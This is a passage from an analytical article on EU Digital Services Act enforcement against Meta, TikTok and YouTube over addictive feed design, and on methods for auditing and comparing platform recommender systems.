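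The Commission's second objection is to Meta's safeguards. It considers the time limits too easy to dismiss, including those on by default for teenagers. It says that parental controls work only for parents with enough time and technical skill, and that links to mental health advice on a separate page don't do enough.

These objections closely resemble those the European Commission raised about TikTok in February. The Commission lists as evidence Meta's risk assessments, internal data and answers to questions, along with published research and interviews with experts. It doesn't list test accounts. Those sources are probably the right evidence for a claim about what Meta failed to consider, and a bot study would have added little.

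Audits would matter more for checking a remedy. The European Commission suggests that Meta switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, which anyone with a phone could verify. It also wants effective breaks and a recommender that is "less engagement-oriented". Auditors need usage data to find out whether breaks work. The change to the recommender is too vague to test until somebody decides what counts as engagement.

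Meta can still contest all of this. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and the announcement largely strategic and symbolic. The DSA's articles don't mention infinite scroll, but one of its recitals names interface design that may stimulate behavioural addiction as a source of risk, so the Commission's reading has some support in the text.

None of this shows whether Reels traps people in rabbit holes, which the Commission is investigating separately. Its November 2026 findings on the same effect concern only TikTok.

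The European Commission's enforcement has gone much less far against YouTube than against TikTok. According to its enforcement list of 6 November 2026, the Commission has sent YouTube five requests for information since 2023 but has not opened proceedings. TikTok has received five sets of preliminary findings since May 2025. Two of the requests to YouTube directly concern its recommender. EUbusiness reports that in one, the Commission asked for the parameters of YouTube's algorithms and their role in risks to elections, children and mental well-being, including addictive behaviour and rabbit holes. The other, described in *Commission scrutinises safeguards for minors on Snapchat, YouTube, Apple App Store* (2025), followed reports that harmful content was reaching minors.

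The lack of a case doesn't mean that YouTube complies. YouTube reports 416.6 million monthly users in the EU, compared with Instagram's 259 million. A well-documented anomaly in the Shorts feed could prompt a sixth request.

### When results can be compared

Comparisons between platforms are most reliable when the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an app saves a user's choice to switch profiling off. Researchers can also compare estimates of how common a type of content is if they sample and label it the same way on each platform, as Science Feedback tried to do for misinformation.

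Comparing how strongly the platforms personalise takes much more care. The auditors should test all the platforms in the same weeks, from the same country and on the same kind of device, with control accounts on each. They also have to check the labels separately for each platform, because a model that labels videos accurately from TikTok descriptions may do badly with short Instagram captions.

The same script may expose accounts to different amounts of video on different platforms. Watching 25 cooking videos to the end might take ten minutes on one service and 25 on another. Auditors can match either the number of videos or the viewing time, and ideally they would try both. View counts are a poor way to compare popularity across platforms, because platforms count views differently. Since March 2025, for instance, YouTube has counted a view whenever a Short starts to play.

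The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking of platforms. Suppose that watching cooking videos raises their share from 2 to 12 percent on one platform and from 20 to 40 percent on another. The effect is larger on the second platform in percentage points (20 against 10), but larger on the first in relative terms (a sixfold increase against a doubling). Both comparisons are correct, so auditors should report both.

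Auditors also need local knowledge. Escher and colleagues repeated their YouTube audit in Algeria, expecting to learn something about French. The most frequent recommendations were recitations of the Quran, and the researchers decided they couldn't interpret the results without knowing more about local concerns.

Comparing platforms can show what is feasible. If Instagram can keep a rejected topic out of most users' feeds for 28 days, TikTok and YouTube would struggle to argue that no reasonable safeguard could do the same. They could still object that their videos or users are different, but a regulator could test that claim. A platform can't defend itself by showing that a competitor's feed is worse, because the DSA requires each platform to deal with its own risks.
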